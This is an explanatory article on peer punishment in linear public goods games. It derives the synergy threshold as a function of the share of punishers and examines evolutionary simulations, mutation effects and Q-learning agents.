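# Peer punishment and the synergy threshold in public goods games played by learning agents

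## The public goods game, costly punishment and two ways of adapting

The public goods game models a group project that benefits every member, including those who paid nothing towards it. Each player decides whether to put money into a shared pot. The pot is multiplied by a fixed factor, and everyone takes an equal share. A player who takes a share without paying in is called a free rider, or defector. Economists run the game with human volunteers, biologists use it to study how cooperation can evolve among selfish individuals, and computer scientists use it to study how groups of agents behave when each learns from its own reward alone.

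Many versions of the game let players pay to fine each other. Evolutionary models of large populations predict that cooperation backed by such fines appears once the pot's multiplier passes a threshold, and that this threshold drops as punishers become more common. Strategies in these models spread by reproduction. Artificial agents mostly learn their behaviour in other ways, such as through trial and error or training on human text, so the same predictions may not hold for them.

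### The game and its dilemma

Hintze and Adami (2012), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, set the game up as follows. A group has k + 1 members, meaning one focal player and k co-players. Each member either contributes 1 unit (cooperates) or contributes nothing (defects). The game multiplies the total by r, the synergy factor, and splits the result equally among all k + 1 members, whoever paid. If N_C of the co-players cooperate, the focal player earns

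- by cooperating: P_C = r(N_C + 1)/(k + 1) − 1
- by defecting: P_D = r N_C/(k + 1)

The game is linear because each extra unit in the pot adds the same amount, r/(k + 1), to everyone's share. Experimental economists call this fraction the marginal per capita return.

With five players (k = 4) and r = 3, each contributed unit becomes 3 units, and every player, including the contributor, receives 0.6 units.

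| | Pot after multiplying | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five cooperate | 15 | 2 | – | 10 |
| One defects | 12 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| All five defect | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The lone defector gains 0.4 by keeping the unit, and the other four lose 0.6 each. The gain from defecting is 0.4 however many of the others cooperate, so a player who cares only about their own payoff defects every time. Five such players earn nothing, when they could have earned 2 each by all cooperating.

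In general, a player earns 1 − r/(k + 1) more by defecting than by cooperating against the same co-players. This advantage disappears once r reaches k + 1, because a contributed unit then comes back to its owner in full. Each player earns r − 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects, so the group gains from cooperation only if r is above 1. A dilemma therefore exists only for 1 < r < k + 1, which for five players means between 1 and 5. With k = 1, the game becomes the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard two-player model of the same conflict, and the range shrinks to between 1 and 2.

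The severity of the dilemma at a given r thus depends on group size. A synergy factor of 3 creates no dilemma for two players, a moderate one for five, and a severe one for twenty, where each contributed unit returns only 0.15 to its contributor. Comparing experiments therefore requires knowing the group size as well as the multiplier.

### Contributing and harvesting

Researchers often study a second kind of dilemma alongside this one, in which people are tempted to take too much from a shared resource, and so damage it, rather than to contribute too little. Fisheries, forests and groundwater basins are common-pool resources of this kind. As with public goods, it is hard to keep anyone from using them. Ostrom (2009), in her Nobel lecture in economics, *Beyond Markets and States*, distinguishes the two by whether one person's use leaves less for others. A household can enjoy peace or use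 a weather forecast without taking anything from its neighbours, but when one boat lands a fish, no other boat can catch it.

The payoffs differ too. In the laboratory game that Ostrom describes, eight people each divided tokens between a market with a fixed return and a common pool. Each player received a share of the pool's total yield in proportion to the tokens they had put in. That yield followed a curve, so adding tokens eventually did more harm than good. The group would have earned the most with 36 tokens in the pool. Game theory predicted 64, and people put in even more than that. No fixed number multiplies contributions in this game, so it has no synergy factor in the strict sense, and a threshold in r cannot carry over to it directly.

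Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006), in *The Role of Rivalry*, complain that researchers often treat public goods and common-pool dilemmas as the same. They ran one game of each kind, with the same best outcome for the group but different predictions for selfish players, and behaviour in each game quickly moved to the prediction for that game. The distinction matters for learning agents because they are tested in both kinds of environment. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) uses one of each. In Cleanup, agents must leave an apple field to clean the aquifer that feeds it, and in Harvest, they can strip a shared supply of apples. Both include costly punishment as an action. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still makes the same distinction. Cleanup is a public goods problem, but even there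 r is hard to determine, because the number of apples gained from a given amount of cleaning depends on how dirty the aquifer already is.

### Paying to punish

Costly punishment became a central subject largely because people punished others when theory predicted they wouldn't. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put people in groups of four with a marginal return of 0.4, which corresponds to r = 1.6. Without punishment, between 53 and 75 percent contributed nothing in the last of ten periods. When the same four people stayed together and could pay to reduce each other's earnings, 82.5 percent contributed everything in the last period.

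It is less clear whether this leaves groups better off, since fines and the cost of imposing them both destroy money. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people. In their main wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what people had. But it lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale of group earnings where 0 is full defection and 1 is full cooperation. The effect ranged from a 44 percent loss in some settings to a 43 percent gain in others. Ostrom reports a similar result for common pools in her lecture *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*. People who could fine each other raised their gross returns, but then fined each other so much that they lost more than they had gained.

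Evolutionary models reduce all this to a fixed rule for each player. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, combine the choice to contribute with the choice to punish, which gives four strategies. Moralists contribute and punish defectors. Immoralists punish defectors while defecting themselves, like a country that misses its own emissions targets and presses others to meet theirs. Plain cooperators and plain defectors leave punishing alone. Each punisher takes β/k from each defector in the group and pays γ/k to do so. Writing N_C, N_D, N_M and N_I for the number of co-players of each type, the payoffs are:

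| Strategy | Contributes | Punishes defectors | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | yes | no | P_C = r(N_C + N_M + 1)/(k + 1) − 1 |
| Defector | no | no | P_D = r(N_C + N_M)/(k + 1) − β(N_M + N_I)/k |
| Moralist | yes | yes | P_M = P_C − γ(N_D + N_I)/k |
| Immoralist | no | yes | P_I = P_D − γ(N_D + N_I)/k |

(Readers who check the 2012 paper by Hintze and Adami will find defectors where punishers should be in the fine for P_D. It is a misprint, and the averaged payoffs further down the same paper have it right.)

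Because β and γ are divided by k, β is what a defector loses if every co-player punishes, and γ is what a punisher spends if every co-player defects. Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game*, ran one set of simulations with β = 0.8, γ = 0.2 and k = 4. With these values, each act of punishment reduces the defector's payoff by 0.2 and the punisher's by 0.05.

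With these numbers, a defector among four moralists in the five-player game at r = 3 earns 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6, but would have earned 2 by cooperating. Defecting gains a player 0.4 before punishment, and each punisher takes away 0.2, so two punishers cancel the gain and three make cooperating the better choice.

But if three are enough, the fourth moralist can stop punishing. That player saves 0.05 whenever somebody defects and still benefits from the cooperation that the other three enforce. A player who contributes to the pot but leaves the punishing to others is called a second-order free rider. Every moralist has the same incentive to stop, because against the same co-players a plain cooperator never earns less than a moralist, and earns strictly more if at least one of them defects. If enough moralists give up punishing, the fines no longer outweigh the temptation and defecting becomes profitable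 again. *Punish, but not too hard* (2010) describes this as cooperators crowding out the punishers on whom their own survival depends. Immoralists are even worse off, because they pay to punish and other punishers fine them too.

How much this hurts depends on who plays with whom. In a well-mixed population, groups form at random, so cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of players on average. A moralist who deters a defector then helps everyone equally and gains no more from it than a plain cooperator does. If players interact only with their neighbours on a grid, as in the main model of Helbing and colleagues, moralists can cluster and keep more of the benefit for themselves.

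### Selection in a population, learning in an agent

In an evolutionary model, the population changes because some strategies leave more copies than others, while each player's strategy stays fixed. In the simulations of Hintze and Adami, each individual inherits two probabilities, one of contributing and one of punishing. The individuals play, a few are removed, and copies of the survivors replace them, with high scorers more likely to be copied. Occasionally a copy mutates, and a random number between 0 and 1 replaces one of its probabilities. The chance of this is the mutation rate, μ.

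Helbing and colleagues use imitation instead. A player compares its payoff with a neighbour's and copies the neighbour's strategy with a probability that rises the further the neighbour is ahead. With their settings, a player copies a neighbour who is ahead by 1 unit about 88 percent of the time, and one with an equal payoff half the time.

In a very large population with no mutation and no punishment, selection changes the share of cooperators, ρ_C, at the rate ρ_C(1 − ρ_C)(P_C − P_D). Cooperators increase when their payoff, P_C, is higher than the defectors' payoff, P_D, and decrease when it is lower. If ρ_C is 0, it stays at 0 even if cooperators would earn more, because there are no cooperators to copy. Mutation matters because it can introduce them.

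A learning agent changes within its own lifetime. It acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest ways to do this. The agent keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the total reward, now and later, from taking action a in situation s. After each action it corrects that entry:

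new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [R + discount factor × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here R is the reward from the action just taken, s′ is the situation that follows, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action available there. The bracketed term is the error in the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update, and the discount factor, also between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

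Suppose an agent starts with every estimate at 0, uses α = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0, and plays the r = 3 game with four plain cooperators. The first time it cooperates, it earns 2 and its estimate for cooperating rises to 0.2. The second time, the estimate rises to 0.38, and with repetition it approaches 2. The estimate for defecting approaches 2.4, so the agent learns to defect. With four moralists and the punishment parameters above, the estimate for defecting approaches 1.6, so the agent learns to cooperate.

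If the same agent can also punish, each punishment lowers its payoff by 0.05 and brings no immediate return, so with a discount factor of 0 it learns not to punish. A higher discount factor can make punishing worthwhile only if the fine changes what the defector does later, the two meet again, and the agent's estimates link the later improvement to the punishment. In a large well-mixed population, most of the benefit goes to other agents.

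The agent must also try actions that look inferior, or it would never discover that they had become worthwhile. Under a common rule, it chooses at random with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Like mutation, this keeps rare behaviours present. If five agents all prefer cooperating, but each picks at random between cooperating and defecting 10 percent of the time, about 23 percent of rounds will still contain at least one defector to punish. But a random action lasts one round, while a mutant keeps its new strategy for life and can pass it on. So μ = 0.02 and ε = 0.02 are not the same amount of noise, and a threshold may respond differently to each rate.

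Selection also compares individuals with one another, so a moralist can do better relative to a defector by lowering the defector's payoff. A Q-learner compares only its own actions, so it benefits from another player's loss only if its own reward later improves. Learning is harder when all the agents learn at once. Each independent learner updates from its own reward and treats the others as part of its environment, which changes as they learn, so an estimate that was accurate a thousand rounds ago may be wrong now.

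Two questions therefore need separate answers, for both evolved populations and trained agents. The first is when cooperating earns a higher payoff than defecting, given that some of the other players punish. The second is whether punishing spreads when each act of it lowers the punisher's own payoff. At r = 3, four players with a fixed rule to punish would be enough to make a fifth cooperate, but this doesn't show whether any player would learn or evolve to punish.

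## What the equations predict about the threshold

In the five-player game with a synergy factor of r = 3, two punishers among four co-players cancel the gain from defecting. Hintze and Adami's threshold extends this calculation to any synergy factor and uses the average number of punishers instead of an exact count. It takes that average as given, although most of the difficulty lies in determining it.

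### When cooperating pays

Take a very large population that plays in randomly drawn groups. Let ρ_C be the share of players who contribute, whether or not they also punish, and ρ_P the share who punish, whether or not they contribute. A player with k co-players meets kρ_C contributors and kρ_P punishers on average. Hintze and Adami put these averages into the payoffs of a plain cooperator and a plain defector:

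- P_C = r(kρ_C + 1)/(k + 1) − 1
- P_D = r kρ_C/(k + 1) − βρ_P

The average fine is βρ_P because each of the kρ_P punishers takes β/k. Both payoffs contain the term r kρ_C/(k + 1), which is what a player receives from other people's contributions. Subtracting one payoff from the other removes it:

P_C − P_D = r/(k + 1) − 1 + βρ_P

This is the part of a contribution that comes back to its owner, minus the contribution itself, plus the fine that the contributor avoids. Cooperating pays more than defecting when the total is above zero, which happens when r is higher than

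r_c = (k + 1)(1 − βρ_P)

Physicists call this a mean-field calculation because it replaces each player's varied encounters with an average one. Such calculations are often approximate, but this one gives the expected payoffs exactly because every fine and share of the pot grows in proportion to the number of co-players responsible for it. For example, a defector who meets four punishers in one group and none in the next loses as much overall as one who meets two each time.

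With k = 4 and β = 0.8 the threshold becomes 5 − 4ρ_P:

| Share of players who punish | Synergy threshold r_c |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 2 |
| 100% | 1 |

In terms of the marginal per capita return, ξ = r/(k + 1), the condition for cooperating is ξ > 1 − βρ_P, which does not depend on group size. If half the players punish, each unit contributed must return more than 0.6 to the contributor. That requires a synergy factor above 3 in a group of five and above 30 in a group of 50.

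The threshold also does not depend on whether contributing benefits the group. Suppose β is 1 and 90 percent of players punish, so that r_c for five players is 0.5. At r = 0.6, the group gets back only 60 percent of what it contributes, and if everyone contributes fully, each member loses 0.4. Each member still does better by contributing than by withholding and being fined.

The formula depends on several assumptions. The population is infinite, so chance plays no part, and nobody mutates. Groups form at random, so ρ_C and ρ_P are the same for cooperators and defectors, which the subtraction requires. Players meet once, so a fine cannot change what its target does next. Punishers fine only defectors. If some also fined cooperators, part of the βρ_P term would cancel. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, object to imposing this kind of restriction without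 a reason. Their example is a well-known model in which only cooperators may punish and only defectors can be punished, which biases the result towards cooperation before any selection takes place.

### Why both outcomes can be stable

The share of punishers is fixed in the table above. If the punishers are cooperators, their share rises and falls with the level of cooperation, and the calculation must include the cost of punishing. In the later of their two papers, Hintze and Adami let each cooperator punish with probability π. They leave out punishment by defectors because immoralists (defectors who punish) soon went extinct in their simulations.

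If ρ_D is the share of defectors, the share of punishers is now π(1 − ρ_D). A cooperator spends γπρ_D on punishing, on average. The average cooperator's advantage over a defector is therefore

ξ − 1 + βπ(1 − ρ_D) − γπρ_D = ξ − 1 + βπ − π(β + γ)ρ_D

Each additional defector hurts cooperators in two ways, by taking the place of someone who might have punished and by costing money to punish. Cooperation grows only if defectors are scarce enough for the whole expression to be positive. Setting it to zero and solving for the share of cooperators gives the critical starting share:

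(1 − ξ + γπ) / (π(β + γ))

With k = 4, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, the results are:

| Chance that a cooperator punishes (π) | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 5 | Starting share matters for r between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 1 and 6 |
| 0.5 | never grows | 60% | 20% | 3 and 5.5 |
| 0.25 | never grows | never grows | 20% | 4 and 5.25 |

The 60 percent figure is easy to check by hand. At r = 3, a contributor gives up 0.4. If 60 percent of the population are moralists and the rest defect, a moralist's four co-players include on average 2.4 moralists and 1.6 defectors. The moralist loses another 0.08 by punishing the defectors, so its total loss is 0.48, which equals the fine it avoids by contributing.

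The balance at 60 percent is unstable. With π = 1 and these parameters, cooperators' advantage equals their share minus the critical share. At 65 percent, they have an advantage of 0.05, so their share grows, which increases their advantage until everyone cooperates. At 55 percent, they have a disadvantage of 0.05, and their share shrinks to zero. The system is therefore bistable, meaning that it has two stable states, full cooperation and no cooperation.

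Without punishment, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is ξ − 1 whatever the others do. Every mixed start therefore leads to defection when r is below 5 and to cooperation when r is above 5.

*Reward and Punishment in Minigames* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001) had already derived the same result for a simpler game, in which two players can each send the other a gift at a cost c and then fine a co-player who sent nothing. Moralists and defectors balance when the moralists' share is (c + γ)/(β + γ). A contributor to the public good bears a net cost of 1 − ξ, and substituting that for c again gives 60, 40 and 20 percent. The paper also shows that moralists win from more than half of the possible starting points only when 2c is less than β − γ, which in the five-player game means r above 3.5.

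Other punishment schemes give similar results. *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment* (2015) analyzes a scheme in which some cooperators fine defectors, and cooperators may also lose money when their group contains a defector. If the penalties are strong enough to outweigh the net cost of contributing, there is again exactly one mixed equilibrium, and it is unstable. If they are weaker, defection takes over from every mixed starting population.

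Harsher fines do not remove the defecting state either. Raising β tenfold, to 8, lowers the critical share at r = 3 from 60 percent to about 7 percent, but no finite fine brings it to zero, because a lone moralist among defectors has nobody to help fine them. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) also finds that in well-mixed populations, some starting points lead to defection however large the fine is.

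Two stable states should make the outcome depend on history. Imagine that everyone defects at a low synergy factor, and r then rises slowly. A rare moralist meets almost nobody but defectors and pays 0.2 to punish them, so moralists gain nothing until r passes 6. That is higher than the threshold of 5 that applies when nobody punishes at all. Once cooperation has taken over, r can fall almost to 1 before a rare defector does better than the moralists around it. The switch points are far apart, and this gap is the hysteresis that Hintze and Adami predict. (The sentence in their theory section that describes it has the cooperating and defecting phases the wrong way round.)

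They compare it with supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point until a large enough ice crystal forms. In the game, a large enough group of moralists triggers the change.

A gap from r = 1 to r = 6 is the widest possible, though. If some cooperators don't punish, they can invade as soon as r passes 5, because they lose no payoff by punishing. A small, steady inflow of new players also narrows the gap. If moralists always made up 10 percent of the population when defection prevailed, and defectors made up 10 percent when cooperation prevailed, the switch points would be 5.5 and 1.5.

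### Why punishing itself never pays

The critical share compares cooperators as a bloc with defectors. Inside the bloc, a moralist still falls behind a plain cooperator by the cost of punishing:

P_M − P_C = −γρ_D

The difference contains neither r nor β, so raising the synergy factor or the fine cannot make it positive. The difference between an immoralist's payoff and a plain defector's is also −γρ_D. So in one-shot play in a well-mixed population, selection never directly favours punishing, even at synergy factors where punishment makes cooperating more profitable than defecting.

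The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose r = 4 and the population is half moralists and half defectors, plus a handful of plain cooperators. Defectors then earn 1.2, moralists 1.3 and plain cooperators 1.4. Moralists do better than defectors, as the critical share of 40 percent implies, but they lose ground to the plain cooperators they protect.

Moralists can lose ground to plain cooperators without disappearing. Suppose the population starts with 49 percent moralists, 1 percent plain cooperators and 50 percent defectors. If strategies grow in proportion to their payoff advantage, plain cooperators have reached only about 3.5 percent by the time the defectors die out. Punishing reduces a moralist's payoff less when there are fewer defectors, so selection against moralists weakens as the defectors decline.

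Sigmund and colleagues show that selection removes a few defectors from a mixture of moralists and plain cooperators as long as moralists make up more than c/β of it. This condition is the r_c formula solved for ρ_P. In the five-player game, moralists must exceed 50 percent of the mixture at r = 3 and 25 percent at r = 4. But punishing defectors lowers the payoffs of moralists and not those of plain cooperators, so each incursion leaves the population with slightly fewer moralists. Random fluctuations also shift the mixture between incursions. Sigmund and colleagues conclude that the share of moralists eventually falls below c/β, the next defectors spread, and the population ends up defecting in the long run.

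Punishers do worse when players make occasional mistakes. In *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games*, Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox (2015) assume that everyone who means to contribute sometimes fails to. There is then always somebody to punish, so plain cooperators earn more than punishers even when nobody defects deliberately. Without mutation, defection is the only strategy in their game that no other can invade.

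Hintze and Adami are more hopeful that punishers can recover. They expect populations near the threshold to alternate between cooperation and defection. Once defectors are almost gone, the tendency to punish drifts, and if it drifts downwards, the threshold rises and defectors return. In their account, this renews the selective pressure to punish and brings the moralists back. But only the decline follows from the payoffs. When defectors return, a moralist's payoff relative to a plain cooperator's falls from zero to −γρ_D, so selection acts against punishing. Moralists can beat defectors again only if their share of the population first rises past the critical value by some other means, such as chance.

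Some models avoid this problem by tying the two traits together, so that anyone who cooperates also punishes. Punishment then spreads because cooperation does. The equation with π does something similar, since it gives all cooperators the same chance of punishing and so excludes a cooperator who stops punishing.

### What could keep punishers in the population

Drift can preserve punishers for a while because it favors neither moralists nor plain cooperators. According to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), in a population of N cooperators, a single plain cooperator among moralists has a 1/N chance of eventually replacing them all, and a single moralist among plain cooperators has the same chance. In Hintze and Adami's simulations, an inherited probability of punishing that is left to drift is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so it should average one half. For β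 = 0.8, that average puts the threshold at 3.

The average makes the situation look better than it is. If the whole population shared a single value that drifted over time, that value would spend a quarter of the time below the 25 percent needed at r = 4, and one such period is enough for defectors to return.

*Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) suggests that a population may sustain cooperation better if a few free riders remain, because selection then acts differently on punishers and non-punishers. With the payoffs used here, that would do little to sustain cooperation, because free riders end the drift by giving plain cooperators an advantage over punishers.

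Mutation is a steadier source of moralists. Even when selection removes them, some of the random newcomers that mutation constantly supplies are moralists, and a large enough supply keeps the moralists' share above the critical level. Kaiping and colleagues add mutation to the equations for a very large population of defectors, plain cooperators and punishers. When mutation is rare, every starting point leads to a state close to full defection. At an intermediate rate, a second stable state appears, in which nearly everyone contributes and some punish. At a very high rate, only the cooperative state remains.

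The same calculation for a finite population, where chance matters, gave a result less favourable to cooperation. At low and intermediate mutation rates, though not at high ones, the population spent far more of its time at full defection than in any other state, even where the cooperative state attracted more of the starting points in the infinite version.

Some of the cooperation at high mutation rates also comes from the strategy set rather than from selection. Two of the three strategies contribute, so a mutant with a randomly chosen strategy contributes two times out of three. García and Traulsen warn about strategy sets with this kind of imbalance. Hintze and Adami's mutants are not biased toward contributing, and in their simulations higher mutation rates raised the threshold.

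Repeated play changes the payoffs themselves. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, considers defectors who start to contribute once the fines they have suffered exceed what contributing would have cost them. Say that one act of punishment costs the punisher p and the defector q, that contributing has a net cost of c, and that each contribution is worth b to every other member of the group. A loss of q then prompts about q/c extra contributions over the following rounds, each worth b to the punisher. Punishing pays for itself if

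p < qb/c

In the notation used above, p is γ/k, q is β/k, b is ξ and c is 1 − ξ. The condition becomes r > (k + 1)γ/(β + γ), which is r > 1 for the five-player game with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2. At r = 3, a punisher spends 0.05 to impose a fine of 0.2. Contributing has a net cost of 0.4, so the fine offsets the defector's net cost of making half a contribution, which would bring the punisher 0.3. Punishing is always a loss within a single round, but it returns six times its cost if the defector responds and the group stays together.

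Roberts tested this with simulated groups of three, using a pot multiplier of 2 and punishment that cost the punisher 1 and the target 3. In groups that met 20 times, contributors rose from zero to 94 percent of the population, and punishers from zero to 51 percent. When defectors ignored fines, punishers stayed at 0.1 percent. About 2 percent of players punished when groups met only once on average. Four meetings were enough to raise contributions to 93.5 percent.

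Punishers don't take over completely, because other group members get the same benefit without punishing. If one punisher is enough to change a defector's behaviour, punishing is worthwhile only when nobody else does it, so the population settles into a mixture of punishers and non-punishers. Roberts estimates that about two thirds would punish under conditions typical of laboratory experiments. The weak point is that Roberts writes the defectors' response into the simulation. Stubborn defectors never compete against responsive ones, so the result doesn't show that giving in to fines would itself evolve.

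Reputation can also reward punishers. Sigmund and colleagues let cooperators occasionally recognise a player who doesn't punish and defect against that player. Even a small chance of this gives moralists, who cooperate and punish, an edge over plain cooperators when there are no defectors. A population of moralists then becomes stable instead of drifting, though a population of defectors remains stable too.

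The remaining possibility is assortment, meaning that players of one type meet their own kind more often than chance would produce. The terms that cancelled in a well-mixed population no longer do. If a_M is the share of contributors among a moralist's co-players and a_C the share among a plain cooperator's, the difference between their payoffs is

P_M − P_C = [rk/(k + 1)](a_M − a_C) − γ(1 − a_M)

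This can be positive, and a small edge is enough. At r = 3 in the five-player game, a moralist whose co-players are 70 percent contributors does as well as a plain cooperator whose co-players are 67.5 percent contributors. Moralists who cluster on a grid could gain such an edge by driving defectors out of their neighbourhood, and according to *Punish, but not too hard* they also escape direct competition with plain cooperators. Kaiping and colleagues obtained a related effect by splitting the population into islands joined by migration. Defectors did best on each island, but cooperative islands prospered and sent out more migrants, and cooperation stayed common overall.

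Clustering also has a drawback, because a fine deters defectors only if they meet punishers, and clustered punishers meet fewer defectors. That may be why *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* finds that below a certain size of fine, punishers do worse in a structured population than in a well-mixed one.

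## Evolutionary simulations of the threshold and of mutation

The formula r_c = (k + 1)(1 − βρ_P) gives the threshold for any given share of punishers. In a simulation, selection, mutation and chance determine that share. Hintze and Adami published their first simulations in 2010 and a longer set in their 2012 paper, which appeared in a journal in 2015. In five-player groups with a fine of 0.8 and a punishing cost of 0.2, players contributed more than half the time once the synergy factor passed about 4.15, compared with about 5 without punishment. The option to punish therefore lowered the synergy factor needed for cooperation, but neither paper gives much evidence that selection ever favoured punishing.

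### How the simulations work

Each of the 1,024 players inherits a probability of contributing, p_C, and a probability of punishing, p_P. These act as two independent genes, so a player can defect and punish in the same game. Each player has four opponents (k = 4) and plays five games per update, its own and one belonging to each opponent.

Each update replaces 2 percent of the population, about 20 players. Which players leave copies depends on the scores they have accumulated over their lives. On average a player lives for 50 updates and plays 250 games, so a full run of 500,000 updates replaces the population about 10,000 times. Hintze and Adami checked that the population was well mixed, as the threshold formula requires.

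A new random value of p_P enters the population about once every 2.5 updates at a mutation rate of μ = 0.02 per gene, and about once every 50 updates at μ = 0.001.

At the end of a run, the program picks a random player and traces its line of descent, the chain of its ancestors, back to the start, where both probabilities were 0.5. All lineages in a population merge far enough back, so the choice of the final player affects only the most recent part. Hintze and Adami discarded the first 250,000 updates, when the population was still settling, and the last 50,000. They averaged p_C and p_P over the 200,000 in between, and then over many runs.

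These averages don't show how cooperation varied over time. An average p_C of 0.7 could come from players who contributed 70 percent of the time throughout, or from populations that cooperated almost fully for 70 percent of the time and defected for the rest. The line of descent also leaves out mutants whose descendants died out, so it describes the successful lineage rather than the whole population at a given moment.

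### Holding punishment fixed

In the cleanest test of the formula, from the 2012 paper, Hintze and Adami fixed everyone's probability of punishing, p_P, at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent and let only the probability of contributing, p_C, evolve. They ran 100 simulations at each of many closely spaced synergy factors and interpolated to find where p_C crossed one half. The crossings matched r_c = 5 − 4p_P within measurement error.

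They also mention runs with eight co-players, without showing the data, and give the result as 10 − 8p_P. With k = 8 and β = 0.8, however, the formula predicts 9(1 − 0.8p_P), or 9 − 7.2p_P.

| Probability of punishing | k = 8, formula | k = 8, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 7.2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 |

The reported line is exactly right for groups of ten, most likely because someone counted one player too many. A later review, *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods* (Adami, Schossau and Hintze, 2014), supports this explanation. It plots runs for k = 8 and describes the crossing points as precisely those of the general formula.

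The switch from defection to cooperation also became sharper as the fixed level of punishment rose. Hintze and Adami attribute this to two competing stable states created by punishment, but these don't exist when everyone punishes at the same fixed rate. The advantage of contributing is then r/5 − 1 + 0.8p_P regardless of how many others contribute, and contributors and defectors spend the same amount on punishing.

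A likelier cause is how players reproduce. If a player's chance of leaving a copy is proportional to its score, as is usual in such simulations, an advantage of 0.1 matters more when scores are low. Suppose half the population contributes. At r = 5 without punishment, the average payoff per game is 2, so 0.1 is a 5 percent advantage. At r = 2 with 75 percent punishing, fines and punishing costs reduce the average to 0.125, so 0.1 is an 80 percent advantage.

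### Letting punishment evolve

Both genes evolve in the main experiments. Hintze and Adami varied the fine and the cost from 0 to 1 at several synergy factors, keeping μ at 0.02 throughout.

| Synergy factor | Outcome across different fines and costs |
|---|---|
| 3 | Defection, unless punishing is free and the fine is close to 1 |
| 3.5 | Mostly defection, with cooperation at high fines and very low costs |
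| 4 | p_C reaches about 0.8 at high fines and low costs, but not at medium values |
| 4.5 | p_C is above 0.5 for most combinations |
| 5 | Cooperation at almost every combination |

The exception at r = 3 comes from the 2012 paper, which used 20 runs per combination. The 2010 paper used two and found only noise there. The formula explains the exception well. If punishing has no cost, selection does not act against it, so p_P should drift around an average of one half. The threshold is then 5(1 − β/2), which is below 3 only when the fine β is above 0.8.

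Punishment with a low punishing cost γ helped at several synergy factors, although γ doesn't appear in the formula for r_c. The cost must therefore act through the share of punishers. When γ is higher, selection removes punishers faster, which leaves less deterrence.

With a fine of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2, the populations' final state depended on r. At r = 3, p_C and p_P both fell to about 0. At r = 4, the average settled around p_C = 0.7 and p_P = 0.2. At r = 5, nearly everyone contributed, and p_P was about 0.4. These results did not depend on the starting point.

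A finer sweep, with 100 runs at each synergy factor, put the threshold at about 4.15. This doesn't quite agree with the earlier p_C of 0.7 at r = 4, which implies that p_C crossed one half at a lower r. But the 0.7 is an average of only ten runs, and near the threshold a few runs that happen to cooperate can change such an average a lot.

Under the formula, a threshold of 4.15 corresponds to a punisher share of about 0.21, close to the 0.2 observed in the ten runs at r = 4. The formula therefore accounts for the lower threshold once the share of punishers is known, but it could not have predicted 4.15 in advance. If p_P had drifted freely around one half, the threshold would have been 3.

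The control runs had p_P set to zero. In the 2012 paper, p_C then crossed one half very close to r = 5. Near the transition, players also contributed less at a given synergy factor than they did when punishment was available. Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the option to punish caused the difference.

The effect is modest, though. At r = 4.15, each contributed unit returns 0.83 to the contributor, who therefore loses only 0.17. A dilemma exists for every synergy factor between 1 and 5, and with these parameters punishment resolved it only in the top fifth of that range, where the dilemma is weakest.

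### What mutation does to the threshold

The 2010 paper compares mutation rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.02, with 100 runs at each value of the synergy factor r. At the highest rate, some cooperation appeared at the lowest r, but p_C crossed one half at the highest r. At lower rates, the curve was steeper and reached a higher level of cooperation. According to the 2012 paper, the threshold depends weakly on mutation. Its threshold of 4.15 comes from runs at μ = 0.02, so by the 2010 trend the threshold should be somewhat lower at lower mutation rates.

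Random mutation explains the early start. A mutant's new p_C averages one half, which is higher than almost everyone's in a defecting population and lower than almost everyone's in a cooperating one. Frequent mutation therefore raises the low end of the curve and lowers the high end. The authors compare this with impurities in a material, which can make an abrupt phase change gradual.

This rounding does not by itself move the threshold. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, proved as much for a public goods game without punishment, using a different rule of adaptation. In their model, a randomly chosen player compares its payoff with what it would have earned from the other action, and is more likely to switch the more it would gain. If a player mutates to each of the two actions with probability m, the long-run level of cooperation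 is

p_C = (1 − 2m)Φ + m

where Φ is the level without mutation. Suppose 12 percent of players would contribute at r = 4, 50 percent at r = 5 and 88 percent at r = 6. With m = 0.1, the figures become about 20, 50 and 80 percent. The curve flattens but still crosses one half at r = 5.

The proof requires that a player's gain from switching strategies does not depend on what the others do. This condition would still hold if everyone punished at a fixed rate and players compared average payoffs. It fails when punishing evolves, because the gain from contributing then depends on how many others punish, and the cost of punishing depends on how many others defect. Mutation can then move the threshold by changing the share of punishers.

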